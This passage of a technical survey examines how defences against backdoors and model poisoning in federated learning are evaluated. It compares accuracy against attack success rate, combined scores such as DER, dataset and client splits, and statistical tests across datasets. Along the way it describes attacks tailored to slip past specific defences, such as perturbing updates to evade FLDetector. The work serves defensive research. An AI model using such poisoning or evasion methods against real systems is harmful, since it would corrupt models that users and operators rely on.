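because the backdoored model is 6 points better on clean inputs and 70 points worse on triggered ones. With c = 100, q = 6/7,006, or about 0.09%. The defended model is then the better choice if more than roughly one input in 1,200 carries the trigger.

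*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also argues, without algebra, that whether a loss of clean accuracy is acceptable depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm an error on an attacked input does. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "weighted robust accuracy" for the average of accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy on attacked inputs, weighted by how common each type of input is. Both papers concern inputs altered after training, but the same arithmetic applies to a backdoor.

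Xu and colleagues use a different weight, the probability p that a model contains a backdoor. They calculate a defence's expected cost as (1 − p) times its cost on a clean model plus p times its cost on a poisoned one. Benchmarks that test only poisoned models in effect assume p = 1. For one attack, four pairs of defences swapped ranks at values of p below 0.24, though no such reversal held up on two other attacks.

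### When the attacker chooses q

An average over q makes sense if triggered inputs turn up at a stable rate, as foggy images do for a car's camera. But an attacker can decide, once the model is in use, how often to use the trigger and on which inputs.

Suppose a bank screens a million payments a day, expects 100 triggered ones, and must choose between the backdoored model and the defended one. The defended model would make about 60,000 more errors a day on ordinary payments and 70 fewer on triggered ones. If a triggered error costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the backdoored model is cheaper. But once the bank installs the backdoored model, the attacker can send 10,000 triggered payments a day, and the defended model would then be cheaper.

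The attacker also has more reason to use a backdoor that works well, so q is likely to be higher for models with low robust accuracy. Using the same q for every model therefore tends to favour the vulnerable ones. Robust accuracy may also be too optimistic, because the attacker can choose the inputs on which the trigger works best. Carlini and colleagues similarly distinguish between average-case and worst-case robustness, and note that a few hundred random samples can estimate only the first.

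Reporting the value of q at which two models tie is safer than picking one. A reader who learns that the models tie at 0.09% can judge whether an attacker could exceed that share. In most systems open to the public, an attacker probably could.

### Ways to report the pair

The simplest option is to report both clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) and let readers weigh them. The only requirement is that both numbers come from the same model. If a table combines the best clean accuracy from one round with the lowest ASR from another, no single model produced both results. The table should also include robust accuracy where possible, because clean accuracy and ASR give only a lower bound on the gap.

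Many papers on backdoor defences do not report clean accuracy. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 such defences in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, which is separate from the federated benchmark also called *SoK*. Papers at security conferences reported an attack success rate for about 80% of the defences, but a clean accuracy for only about 39%. At AI conferences, the shares were about 65% and 48%.

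The *Venomancer* results show how much the choice of format can matter. The last column is a combined score, calculated for this report from the other two.

| Rule or defence | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Combined score (DER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 68.48 | 88.08 | n/a |
| Norm clipping | 66.28 | 98.30 | 0.49 |
| RFLBAT | 64.62 | 97.55 | 0.48 |
| DeepSight | 60.73 | 92.48 | 0.46 |
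| FedRAD | 57.74 | 93.75 | 0.45 |
| Robust learning rate (RLR) | 56.56 | 71.58 | 0.52 |
| Multi-Krum | 55.82 | 89.01 | 0.44 |
| Krum | 54.83 | 86.40 | 0.44 |
| Weak DP | 10.29 | 10.71 | 0.60 |

A trade-off plot puts clean accuracy on one axis and ASR on the other, with one point per method. A reader can discard any method if another has both higher accuracy and lower ASR, provided the differences are larger than the variation between runs. Here, plain averaging beats five of the eight defences on both measures, and RLR beats Krum, which leaves plain averaging, RLR and Weak DP. Weak DP remains because no other method has a lower ASR, but the plot clearly shows that its accuracy is at the bottom of the scale.

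*BackdoorBench* (2024) plots both clean accuracy and robust accuracy against attack success rate (ASR). Tusar and Sazid use a similar plot for intrusion detectors under a strong trigger. The methods they plot vary widely in usefulness, with class-averaged F1 scores from about 0.3 to 0.7, but all have similarly high ASR. Ranking the methods by F1 or ASR alone would hide this pattern.

Evaluators can exclude useless models by setting a minimum clean accuracy and comparing attack success rate (ASR) only among the methods above it. Xu and colleagues argue that a test for low ASR needs this minimum because a defence can otherwise pass by making the model useless. In Abad and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet-1K, a dataset of photos in 1,000 classes, every defence except one either left a high ASR or cut clean accuracy to almost zero. A minimum clean accuracy would exclude the latter group from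 the ASR comparison.

Using a floor means treating a model just below it as worthless and giving no credit for extra accuracy above it. The result can depend heavily on the floor chosen. In the *Venomancer* table, RLR has the lowest ASR among the methods that meet a 50% floor, but plain averaging has the lowest among those that meet a 60% floor, so by this criterion no defence is worth using. Evaluators should therefore set the floor before they see the results, based on what the application needs.

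Combined scores make ranking easy but require the strongest assumptions. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) uses weighted robust accuracy with equal weights for clean and robust accuracy, which amounts to assuming that half of all inputs are attacked. An undefended model with 93.35% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy scores 46.68%, which could be mistaken for mediocre robustness.

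The defence effectiveness rating (DER), which goes with *BackdoorBench*, uses ASR instead:

DER = ½ · [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1]

The falls in ASR and clean accuracy are both measured from the model without the defence to the model with it, as fractions of 1. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. The formula gives one point of ASR the same weight as one point of clean accuracy, whatever the application and however rare the trigger. Without the two maximums, it would rank defences applied to the same attacked model by clean accuracy minus ASR.

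DER ranks Weak DP first in the *Venomancer* results. Weak DP lowered ASR by 77 points and clean accuracy by 58, so the formula scores it as a net gain even though it destroyed the model. Norm clipping raised ASR by 10 points, but the maximums in the formula turn that increase into zero, so its DER is 0.49 instead of 0.44.

The other maximum in DER hides gains in clean accuracy, which can be a sign that something is wrong with the baseline. Xu and colleagues found that three of *BackdoorBench*'s sixteen attacks used a training schedule that never lowered the learning rate, so the poisoned models were undertrained. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of these models and of matching models with no backdoor. DER set the apparent gain to zero in 13 of the 15 results they checked for these attacks, so readers could not have detected the problem from the score alone.

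A combined score can also influence how researchers tune a defence. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) selects the operating point with the highest DER for its method, to balance the two aims. An operator who doesn't know the trigger cannot compute DER, so the score at this setting shows what the method can achieve with the right threshold. An operator choosing a threshold from clean data alone may get a worse result.

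## Why a ranking of aggregation rules on a few datasets may not hold elsewhere

A typical paper on a new aggregation rule compares it with older ones on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing photos) and CIFAR-10. If the new rule keeps the highest accuracy under attack on all three, the paper concludes that it is more robust. Some papers use fewer datasets. *StratFL* (October 2026), for example, tests its defence only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten clients, although it tries nine shares of malicious clients, from 10% to 90%.

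Calling one aggregation rule "more robust" than another implies that it will also do better in federations where nobody has tested it. For that to be true in a group of hospitals, for example, the good test result must be due to the rule rather than to an easy task, and it must hold when the data, clients and scale change. If the ranking is based on three datasets, they must also be enough to rule out luck.

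### Easy tasks make defences look good

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences. According to their abstract, about 30% used only MNIST, but the survey section could also mean that 30% used MNIST, alone or with other datasets. Only 20% used FEMNIST, which is naturally split by writer. About half gave the clients IID data, and 24% tested the cross-device setting. The popular datasets were all for image classification, although next-word prediction on phone keyboards is one of the best-known uses of federated learning.

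They then re-tested three defences with 20% of clients malicious. Under the trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on MNIST (2 points, according to another passage) and by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. Someone who saw only the MNIST result might credit the trimmed mean with stopping the attack. A run with plain averaging would help to check this, because if accuracy also fell by only about a point, the test could not be used to distinguish the two rules.

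The other two defences, FLDetector and FedRecover, also did much better on the easier datasets.

| Dataset | Malicious clients that FLDetector missed (%) | Accuracy that FedRecover did not restore (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0 | 2.5 |
| FEMNIST | 100 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | not in this test | 19 |

Testing on a second dataset can give false reassurance, as FLDetector's results show. It caught every malicious client and flagged no honest ones on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, even after Khan and colleagues added noise to the features or labels, but it flagged no clients on FEMNIST.

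Khan and colleagues attribute these differences to the difficulty of the task. On an easy task, honest clients send similar updates, so a malicious update stands out. A malicious update is harder to detect on a hard task because the honest updates vary more.

Suppose five honest clients send values for one parameter, and a malicious client sends a value just below the lowest honest value. The server uses a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end.

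| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest updates | 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Honest average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Malicious update | 0.47 | 0.0 |
| Trimmed mean of all six | 0.495 | 0.40 |
| Error | 0.005 | 0.10 |

The honest updates are 20 times as spread out on the hard task as on the easy one, and the same attack on the same rule does 20 times as much damage. Attacks are also harder to detect on the hard task. On the easy task, an attacker who sent 0.0 would be 0.48 away from the nearest honest update, while the honest updates are all within 0.04 of each other. On the hard task, 0.0 is closer to an honest update than the honest updates are to one another.

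The theory allows for this. Bareilles and colleagues describe a worst-case definition of robustness that requires a rule's output to stay close to the honest average, but only relative to how much the honest updates differ:

distance from the honest average ≤ constant × spread of the honest updates

A rule can therefore satisfy the definition on every dataset and still be useless on one with a large spread. Easy tasks probably also tolerate larger parameter errors, since a digit classifier with slightly wrong parameters can still tell a 3 from a 7.

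Dataset difficulty may not fully explain these results, because other things changed along with the dataset. The FEMNIST federation had 300 clients, each with their own handwriting, while the MNIST one had 100 clients with an artificial split. CIFAR-10 used a larger model. MNIST's robustness also depended on the training algorithm. With a slower one, the attack lowered accuracy from 92% to 80%, so Khan and colleagues' description of MNIST as "intrinsically robust" is a little too strong.

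### The same dataset, split differently

A dataset such as Fashion-MNIST has no clients, so researchers have to simulate them. Khan and colleagues compared two popular ways of doing this.

Fang and colleagues sorted the clients into as many groups as there are classes and matched each group with one class. Each group gets a chosen fraction of its class's data, called the bias, and the other groups share the rest. Each group's data is then divided at random among its clients, so clients in the same group have very similar data, and all clients have about the same amount. With a Dirichlet split, both the amount of data and the number of classes vary widely from client to client, which Khan and colleagues consider closer to real federations.

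They attacked the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST under both.

| Split | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Attack impact (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped, bias 0.1 | 89 | 84 | 5 |
| Grouped, bias 0.9 | 84 | 75 | 9 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 88 | 80 | 8 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 86 | 59 | 27 |

At the most uneven settings, the Dirichlet split looks slightly easier than the grouped one when there is no attack, but the attack does three times as much damage on the Dirichlet split. The description "non-IID Fashion-MNIST" alone could refer to either. Groups of similar clients help the defence, as easy tasks do, by keeping many of the honest updates close together.

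These figures don't isolate the effect of the method, since a bias of 0.9 and an α of 0.1 don't represent the same amount of unevenness. With ten classes, a bias of 0.1 gives every group a tenth of every class, so the split is even.

In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), an attack designed against the trimmed mean raised its error rate on Fashion-MNIST by 26 points, from 21% to 47%. Reported losses for the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST therefore range from 5 to 27 points.

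How the data is split across clients can also change which rule looks better. *Giskard* (2026) proposes a version of the median that works on encrypted updates and compares it with the trimmed mean on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at several levels of Dirichlet skew. The median performed about as well as the trimmed mean until the skew became severe. Testing at several levels shows roughly where a ranking stops holding, which adding another dataset at a single level would not.

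### The number of clients

Khan and colleagues also tested plain averaging on StackOverflow, a collection of posts from a programming forum in which each of 342,477 users is a client. The server sampled 50 clients in each of 1,500 rounds. With 20% of clients malicious, the attack did serious damage. With less than 5% malicious, it had no effect. (A few lines later, they put the threshold at 2%.)

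Controlling 20% of the users would mean compromising more than 60,000 people's devices, which Khan and colleagues consider impractical. If attackers can realistically control only 1%, the usual ranking may reverse, because any accuracy a defence loses on clean data would then outweigh the damage it prevents.

But plain averaging isn't safe in every large federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that much smaller shares of malicious clients could hurt it on other datasets. With only 0.01% of clients malicious, their model-poisoning attack lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4% on FEMNIST, from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on Purchase. Their attack was stronger than the one in the StackOverflow test, so we can't tell from the two results how much of the difference is due to the dataset. Testing the stronger attack on StackOverflow would help answer that.

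A ranking measured with many clients may not hold in a very small federation. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) tests aggregation rules on three medical datasets with four to six hospitals, making each hospital, and then each pair of hospitals, the attacker in turn. Krum's guarantee covers no malicious clients when there are four hospitals, and only one when there are six. A good result for Krum with 100 clients is therefore little help in deciding whether these hospitals should use it.

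### How far the order changes

*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) compares seven aggregation rules on three datasets under six attacks. The experiments used IID data and 25 clients, nine of them malicious. The paper's own rule, CRAFT, compresses each update and measures how the compression distorts it. It then gives less weight to clients whose updates are distorted differently from the majority's.

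Under the LIE ("a little is enough") attack, the final accuracies (%) were as follows.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 52.30 | 55.26 | 72.32 |
| Median | 34.80 | 84.23 | 65.98 |
| Trimmed mean | 40.49 | 76.59 | 66.17 |
| Krum | 23.68 | 89.09 | 30.19 |
| Bulyan | 23.67 | 85.07 | 18.70 |
| DnC | 57.31 | 88.27 | 81.76 |
| CRAFT | 58.83 | 91.97 | 81.13 |

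(DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those that lie furthest out along it.)

Krum ranks second of the seven rules on Fashion-MNIST and sixth on the other two datasets. Plain averaging ranks last on Fashion-MNIST and third on the others. Researchers who tested this attack only on Fashion-MNIST would recommend Krum over plain averaging, and those who tested it only on CIFAR-10 would recommend the reverse.

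The ranking also changes with the attack. On CIFAR-10, Krum had the highest accuracy of the seven rules under the PoisonedFL attack, at 57.43%, but its accuracy under the Min-Sum attack was 10.00%, the same as random guessing.

CRAFT was best against five of the six attacks on Fashion-MNIST, two on CIFAR-10 and none on Purchase. It was never more than 1.7 points behind the best rule, so Shome and Eiers can fairly call it consistent. But its rank on Fashion-MNIST would have been a poor predictor of its rank on Purchase. As in other comparisons of this kind, each dataset had its own model, so some of the changes in ranking may be due to the model.

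Rankings partly carry over from one dataset to another. *SoK* reports the average accuracy of 17 defences and plain averaging under eight model-poisoning attacks, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. FLTrust came first, DnC second and bucketing last on both datasets, but the order in between changed a lot. Plain averaging beat Krum on MNIST (62.4% to 58.4%) and lost to it on CIFAR-10 (57.2% to 60.2%). Auror, which looks for clients whose most informative parameters are unusual, fell from sixth on MNIST to fourteenth on CIFAR-10, while the geometric median rose from twelfth to fifth.

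The rank correlation between the MNIST and CIFAR-10 rankings is about 0.58, excluding one defence that failed to run on CIFAR-10. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relationship. So a ranking on MNIST is some evidence about the ranking on CIFAR-10, mostly about which rules are at the top and bottom. FLTrust's lead can also be explained by its access to clean data, which most of the other rules lack, and this explanation should apply to other datasets.

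### What winning on three datasets can show

The statistical question is whether a rule that won on every dataset in a paper would win on most others. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) points out that the sample size for this question is the number of datasets, regardless of how many test images each one contains.

The simplest test is the sign test, which counts only wins and losses. If two rules were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning on any dataset. The probability that one of them would win on all N is then

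p = 2 · (1/2)^N

The 2 is there because either rule could be the winner.

| Datasets, all won by the same rule | p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |

If two rules are equally good, one of them will win on all three of three datasets a quarter of the time. To meet the usual 5% standard, a rule needs to win on six datasets out of six, or on eight out of nine if it loses once, because seven out of eight gives p = 0.07. Demšar's table lists five out of five as enough, but the exact p-value is 0.0625, so calculating p directly is safer.

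With three datasets, the evidence is still weak under a one-sided test, which halves p to 0.125. Such a test might be justified if the only question is whether a new rule is better.

Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which also takes into account which differences are larger. It is usually better than the sign test at detecting real differences, but when one rule wins on every dataset, the two tests give the same exact p-value. With three datasets, that p-value can't be below 0.25, however large the differences are.

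When one aggregation rule beats six others on three datasets, the important comparison is with its closest rival. If all seven rules were equally good, the chance that some rule would win on all three datasets would be only 1/49, or about 2%. Such a sweep is therefore evidence that the seven are not all equal, but hardly anyone believes they are. If five of the rules are clearly bad and the other two are equally good, one of those two will still win on every dataset half of the time with two datasets and a quarter of the time with three.

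Comparing every rule with every other makes things worse, because some pairs will differ by chance. For this case Demšar recommends ranking the k rules on each dataset and averaging the ranks. By the Nemenyi test, two rules differ significantly if their average ranks are at least this far apart:

critical difference = q · √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

For seven rules at the 5% level, q is 2.949. With three datasets, the mean ranks of two rules must differ by at least 5.2 (the critical difference) for the difference to be significant. The largest possible difference is 6, so one rule would have to come first almost every time and the other last. The formula is only approximate for so few datasets. *Should we use the post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) also states that researchers have to correct for the number of comparisons, but it recommends replacing significance tests with Bayesian ones.

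### Seeds and similar datasets

Repeating a small comparison with more seeds, a common response to doubts about it, makes the result on each dataset more precise but provides no evidence about other datasets.

Suppose that rule X's lead over rule Y varies from dataset to dataset with a standard deviation of 6 points, and from run to run on the same dataset with a standard deviation of 2 points. With N datasets and S seeds on each, the standard error of the average lead is

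√(6²/N + 2²/(N·S))

Three datasets with one seed each give a standard error of 3.7 points. Using ten seeds per dataset lowers it only to 3.5, while using ten datasets with one seed each lowers it to 2.0 with a third as many runs. Multiple seeds per dataset are still necessary because Demšar's method assumes that the score on each dataset is reliable.

Similar datasets are also a weak substitute for independent ones. The sign test assumes that the datasets are independent, but MNIST and Fashion-MNIST both contain 70,000 small greyscale images in ten equally common classes, and Khan and colleagues trained the same model on both. A rule that does well on one will probably do well on the other. If the results on three datasets had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, they would provide about as much evidence as one and a half independent datasets.

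Results for different attacks on the same dataset tend to agree, so they aren't independent. Among Shome and Eiers's 18 combinations of dataset and attack, DnC beat CRAFT under all six attacks on Purchase, and CRAFT beat DnC under five of the six on Fashion-MNIST. Treating the 18 combinations as separate trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

Some recent papers use a wider range of datasets. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) uses two image datasets, two tabular datasets and two text datasets. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* also uses six datasets, but four of them are image datasets.

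No statistical test corrects for researchers choosing datasets because their rule does well on them. To see how his tests behaved, Demšar simulated researchers who were more likely to pick datasets that favoured one method, and remarked that doing this knowingly in a real evaluation would be cheating. A milder form of this bias may be hard to avoid. Someone who spends months improving a rule on CIFAR-10 and then reports its accuracy on CIFAR-10 has fitted the rule to that dataset, even if they never trained on the test images.

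### Averages and wins can disagree

Even with enough datasets, there is more than one way to decide which rule did best. Suppose two rules have these accuracies under attack.

| | Dataset 1 (%) | Dataset 2 (%) | Dataset 3 (%) | Mean (%) | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 98 | 40 | 70 | 69.3 | 2 |
| Rule B | 96 | 48 | 68 | 70.7 | 1 |

Rule A wins on two of the three datasets, but rule B has the higher mean because of its 8-point lead on dataset 2. The rules tie on the Wilcoxon test because the ranks of the differences add up to 3 for each rule.

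Taking the mean gives a point of accuracy the same weight on every dataset. Switching from A to B doubles the error rate on dataset 1, from 2% to 4%, but cuts it from 60% to 52% on dataset 2, where neither model is much use. Demšar doubts that averages over unrelated datasets mean much, and notes that one extreme result can dominate them. He makes an exception for related problems, such as records of the same disease from several hospitals.

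Counting wins has the opposite fault, because a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as one of 40. A rule that is slightly ahead on most datasets but collapses on one will look excellent, even though the collapse may matter most for a defence.

In the comparison by Shome and Eiers, the choice between CRAFT and DnC depends on how one combines the results.

| Summary of the published accuracies | CRAFT | DnC |
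|---|---|---|
| Mean over all 18 combinations (%) | 75.0 | 74.4 |
| Combinations in which it beat all other rules | 7 | 8 |
| Combinations in which it beat the other of the two | 9 | 9 |
| Datasets on which it had the higher mean | 2 | 1 |

CRAFT and DnC seem about equally accurate. A reason to prefer CRAFT is that, unlike DnC, it does not need an estimate of the number of malicious clients.

The choice of summary also affects how easily someone could manipulate a ranking. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) measures on how many datasets a language model's scores would have to change for it to move up a leaderboard. On MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects, overturning a ranking based on average win rate typically required changes in about 25 more subjects than overturning one based on average score. Aggregation rules are usually tested on far fewer datasets, so either kind of ranking is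 easier to overturn. Publishing the accuracy on every dataset lets readers apply whichever summary suits their purpose.

### What small benchmarks are good for

Using fewer datasets leaves more of the budget for testing other things thoroughly. *SoK* covers 2,040 settings, combining 15 attacks, 17 defences, two training algorithms, two levels of heterogeneity and two datasets. With six datasets, the same design would need 6,120. On a fixed budget, testing more attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 may well reveal more about a new rule than testing one weak attack on six datasets.

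Familiar datasets also allow comparison with earlier work. Khan and colleagues checked that their version of FedRecover matched the original results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST before testing it on new datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, they could not reach the published accuracy with the published learning rate and had to use one ten times as high. If they had tested only on FEMNIST, they would have had no published figure to compare with and might have mistaken poor tuning for a failure of the method.

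A small benchmark can refute a general claim, because one counterexample is enough. The FEMNIST results show that FLDetector doesn't reliably find malicious clients, and Krum's 10.00% on CIFAR-10 under Min-Sum shows that Krum doesn't withstand every attack when 36% of clients are malicious. Success on the same dataset would support only the narrower claim that the rule works on that data, with that split, against that attack.

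## How attacks, settings and random seeds change a comparison

Even on one dataset with one split, the ranking of aggregation rules depends on the attack, the training settings and the random seed. The attack probably matters most, because a rule can only be robust against something in particular. Evaluators can run only a few of the possible attacks, so

accuracy under the worst possible attack ≤ lowest accuracy under any attack tested

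A results table gives an upper limit on an aggregation rule's robustness. A weak attack leaves this limit high for every rule, including plain averaging. The remaining differences mostly reflect how well each rule learns without an attack.

### Weak, strong and tailored attacks

About 40% of the 50 defence papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed relied on simple attacks, such as sending random noise, flipping labels or reversing the sign of an update. Strong attacks also differ in how much they reduce accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST with very uneven data (α = 0.1), Fang and colleagues' attack cut the trimmed mean's accuracy from 86% to 59%, while Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's cut it to 51%. A paper that used only the first attack would have reported an accuracy 8 points higher than one that used only the second.

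Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack is stronger because it adapts the direction of its perturbation to the data and searches in each round for the largest perturbation that still gets past the aggregation rule.

An attacker can also tailor the attack to one defence. FLDetector removes clients whose updates stray too far from a prediction. Khan and colleagues had malicious clients make the same prediction and send it back with a small perturbation, about as large as the average gap between predictions and real updates. FLDetector caught every malicious client on MNIST under the standard attack. With FedAvg training, it missed all of them under the tailored attack, whether they made up 5% or 20% of the clients. However, the detection figures don't measure how much accuracy the model lost, and an update that close to the prediction may do little harm.

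Simple attacks are not always weak. *SoK* reports the model's accuracy under each attack, averaged over the defences it tests, two training algorithms, and IID and non-IID data.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 95.1 |
| Random noise | 50.3 | 66.5 |
| Sign flipping | 54.2 | 57.9 |
| Fang and colleagues' attack | 50.5 | 60.9 |
| LIE | 70.1 | 57.6 |

On CIFAR-10, random noise did as much damage as Fang and colleagues' far more elaborate attack, but on MNIST it was the second weakest of the eight model-poisoning attacks. LIE barely affected CIFAR-10 but was among the strongest attacks on MNIST. *SoK* attributes LIE's weakness on CIFAR-10 to the standard formula for the size of its perturbation, which gives too small a value on that dataset. A defense that appears robust against LIE may therefore have been tested only against an untuned version of the attack.

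These results can be reconciled with Khan and colleagues' warning about simple attacks because the two papers measure different things. *SoK* averages over many defences, some of which cope badly with very large updates, and it describes a version of Fang and colleagues' attack that targets Krum. Khan and colleagues tailored their attacks to the rule they were testing. A real server uses one rule, and an attacker who knows which one will choose whatever works against it. The lowest accuracy across attacks is therefore more useful to a defender than the average.

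The attacker's goal can also reverse a ranking. These are *SoK*'s averages on CIFAR-10.

| Rule | Accuracy under model poisoning (%) | ASR under label flipping and backdoors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 57.2 | 57.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 61.8 | 62.2 |
| Median | 68.8 | 54.5 |
| Krum | 60.2 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 64.6 | 8.6 |

The median is the best of these five rules against model poisoning, which here was mostly untargeted, but it hardly reduces the attack success rate (ASR). Krum is only slightly better than plain averaging against model poisoning but far better against the other attacks. A paper that tested only one kind of attack could recommend either rule, depending on which attack it tested.

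### When plain averaging comes first

*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) proposes a defence for federations that have no central server. Clients check each other's updates, and an update passes if its size and direction are close enough to those of the peers' updates. The paper tests the defence on PathMNIST, a set of colon tissue images in nine classes, with 20 clients, four of them malicious. On non-IID data, the accuracies (%) over the last ten of 50 rounds were as follows.

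| Attack | Plain averaging | PoCQ | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.57 | 77.59 | 76.89 | 45.53 |
| LIE | 77.02 | 76.74 | 76.22 | 55.28 |
| Fang and colleagues' attack | 76.76 | 76.37 | 72.90 | 41.88 |
| Random noise | 74.65 | 76.81 | 75.38 | 44.20 |
| Sign flipping | 67.94 | 77.21 | 67.65 | 42.51 |

Plain averaging had the highest accuracy of the paper's seven methods under LIE and under Fang and colleagues' attack. The two attacks lowered its accuracy by only 0.55 and 0.81 points, so even a perfect defence could have improved it very little. Someone who ran only these attacks might conclude that defences aren't worth using, even though PoCQ adds 9 points under sign flipping.

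Abed and colleagues explain that four attackers did less damage than the occasional rejection of an honest update. This is plausible for Fang and colleagues' attack, where PoCQ rejected 4.6% of the honest updates. It fits LIE less well, because there PoCQ rejected only 0.1% of the honest updates and none of the malicious ones, so it combined almost the same updates as plain averaging. The gap of 0.28 points must come mainly from the weights PoCQ gives clients with different reputations, or from chance. Chance is a serious possibility because the paper's counts of malicious clients imply a single run per attack.

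Another of their experiments suggests how large the chance variation might be. Abed and colleagues varied the strength of the random noise over a sixteenfold range. PoCQ kept out 2% of the malicious updates at the weakest setting and all of them at the strongest, and accuracy rose from 74.65% at the weakest to 77.15% at the strongest. They conclude that noise too faint to detect is also too faint to matter. But 74.65% is almost 3 points below PoCQ's accuracy without an attack. Either the faint noise did some damage, or separate runs can differ by about 3 points, in which case a lead of 0.28 points is too small to show a real difference.

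Accuracy can also drop abruptly as the share of malicious clients rises. Under sign flipping, PoCQ's accuracy was 77.6% with eight malicious clients out of 20, but 13.2% with ten. Testing at a single share would not show where this drop occurs.

### The training algorithm

About 40% of the papers in Khan and colleagues' survey trained with FedSGD, in which each client computes a single gradient per round. FedAvg clients train for longer before sending an update, so the model needs far fewer rounds. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, FedAvg reached 98% accuracy in 50 rounds, and Fang and colleagues' attack lowered this to 96%. FedSGD ran for 2,000 rounds, and the same attack lowered its accuracy by 12 points.

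Khan and colleagues argue that slow training gives the attacker more time. They are probably right, but they also tuned FedAvg for accuracy while keeping FedSGD close to the set-ups of earlier papers, so part of the difference may come from the tuning. Either way, switching to a faster training algorithm can alone make a new defence look better, unless the older rules are retrained the same way.

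*SoK* also found most untargeted attacks more damaging under FedSGD. Under Fang and colleagues' attack on non-IID CIFAR-10 data, average accuracy was 29.1% with FedSGD and 54.8% with FedOpt, which in this benchmark is equivalent to FedAvg with equal weights.

The pattern is weaker for label flipping and backdoors, and tends to go the other way. *SoK* tested seven such attacks on two datasets at two levels of heterogeneity, and ASR was higher under FedOpt in 17 of the 28 cases. The largest rise was for the Neurotoxin backdoor on IID MNIST, from 15.2% to 74.6%. Longer local training gives a malicious client more time to train the backdoor into its copy of the model. The algorithm that protects better against one kind of attack may therefore make the other kind more successful.

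### The same defences under different conditions

Tusar and Sazid studied defences that rely on a small trusted dataset in federated network intrusion detectors. Each federation had ten clients, of which normally at most two were malicious. The attackers added a trigger to hostile traffic so that the model would label it harmless, and also reversed the signs of updates.

The server's trusted data contained at least 1,024 examples and did not overlap with any client's data. Input feature scaling used only training data, so no information about the test set leaked into training. Every configuration ran with six random seeds.

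The paper's own defence, RepGuard, trains a reference model on the trusted data. It then compares each client's model with the reference model on internal features and outputs, and keeps the clients that score best. On the first dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a strong trigger gave these results.

| Rule | Macro-F1 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.296 | 0.950 |
| FLTrust | 0.626 | 0.930 |
| RepGuard | 0.683 | 0.967 |

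Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over classes. RepGuard has the best classifier here and does nothing to stop the backdoor.

On the second dataset, NF-ToN-IoT, ASR was close to 1.0 under every defence but only 0.33 under plain averaging. Tusar and Sazid attribute the low figure to a weak classifier that failed to learn the backdoor properly. Without that explanation, the results would suggest that the defences cause the backdoor. But the paper gives no macro-F1 for plain averaging on this dataset, so readers cannot check how weak the classifier was.

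On the third dataset, NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, the defences did help: ASR was 0.999 under plain averaging and between 0.40 and 0.59 under FLTrust and the RepGuard variants. The best macro-F1 was only 0.212, partly because 96% of the traffic is harmless and some attack classes have very few examples. Ordinary errors may account for part of the remaining 0.40, but the paper does not report how often they occur without poisoning.

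Methods that differ at one trigger strength can perform about the same at another. In Tusar and Sazid's sweep of trigger strengths, RepGuard's ASR at strength 0.5 was a quarter of plain averaging's, with FLTrust in between at 0.23, but by strength 2 all three were at about 1.0. Depending on the strength tested, a paper could truthfully report that RepGuard reduces ASR fourfold or not at all.

The unevenness of the clients' data has a similar effect. With a trigger of strength 1, the success rates were as follows.

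| Rule | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| FLTrust | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| RepGuard | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

RepGuard has a large advantage when the clients' data is very uneven and almost none when it is nearly alike. This is surprising because most defences do better on similar data. A test at only one value of α would not have shown this pattern.

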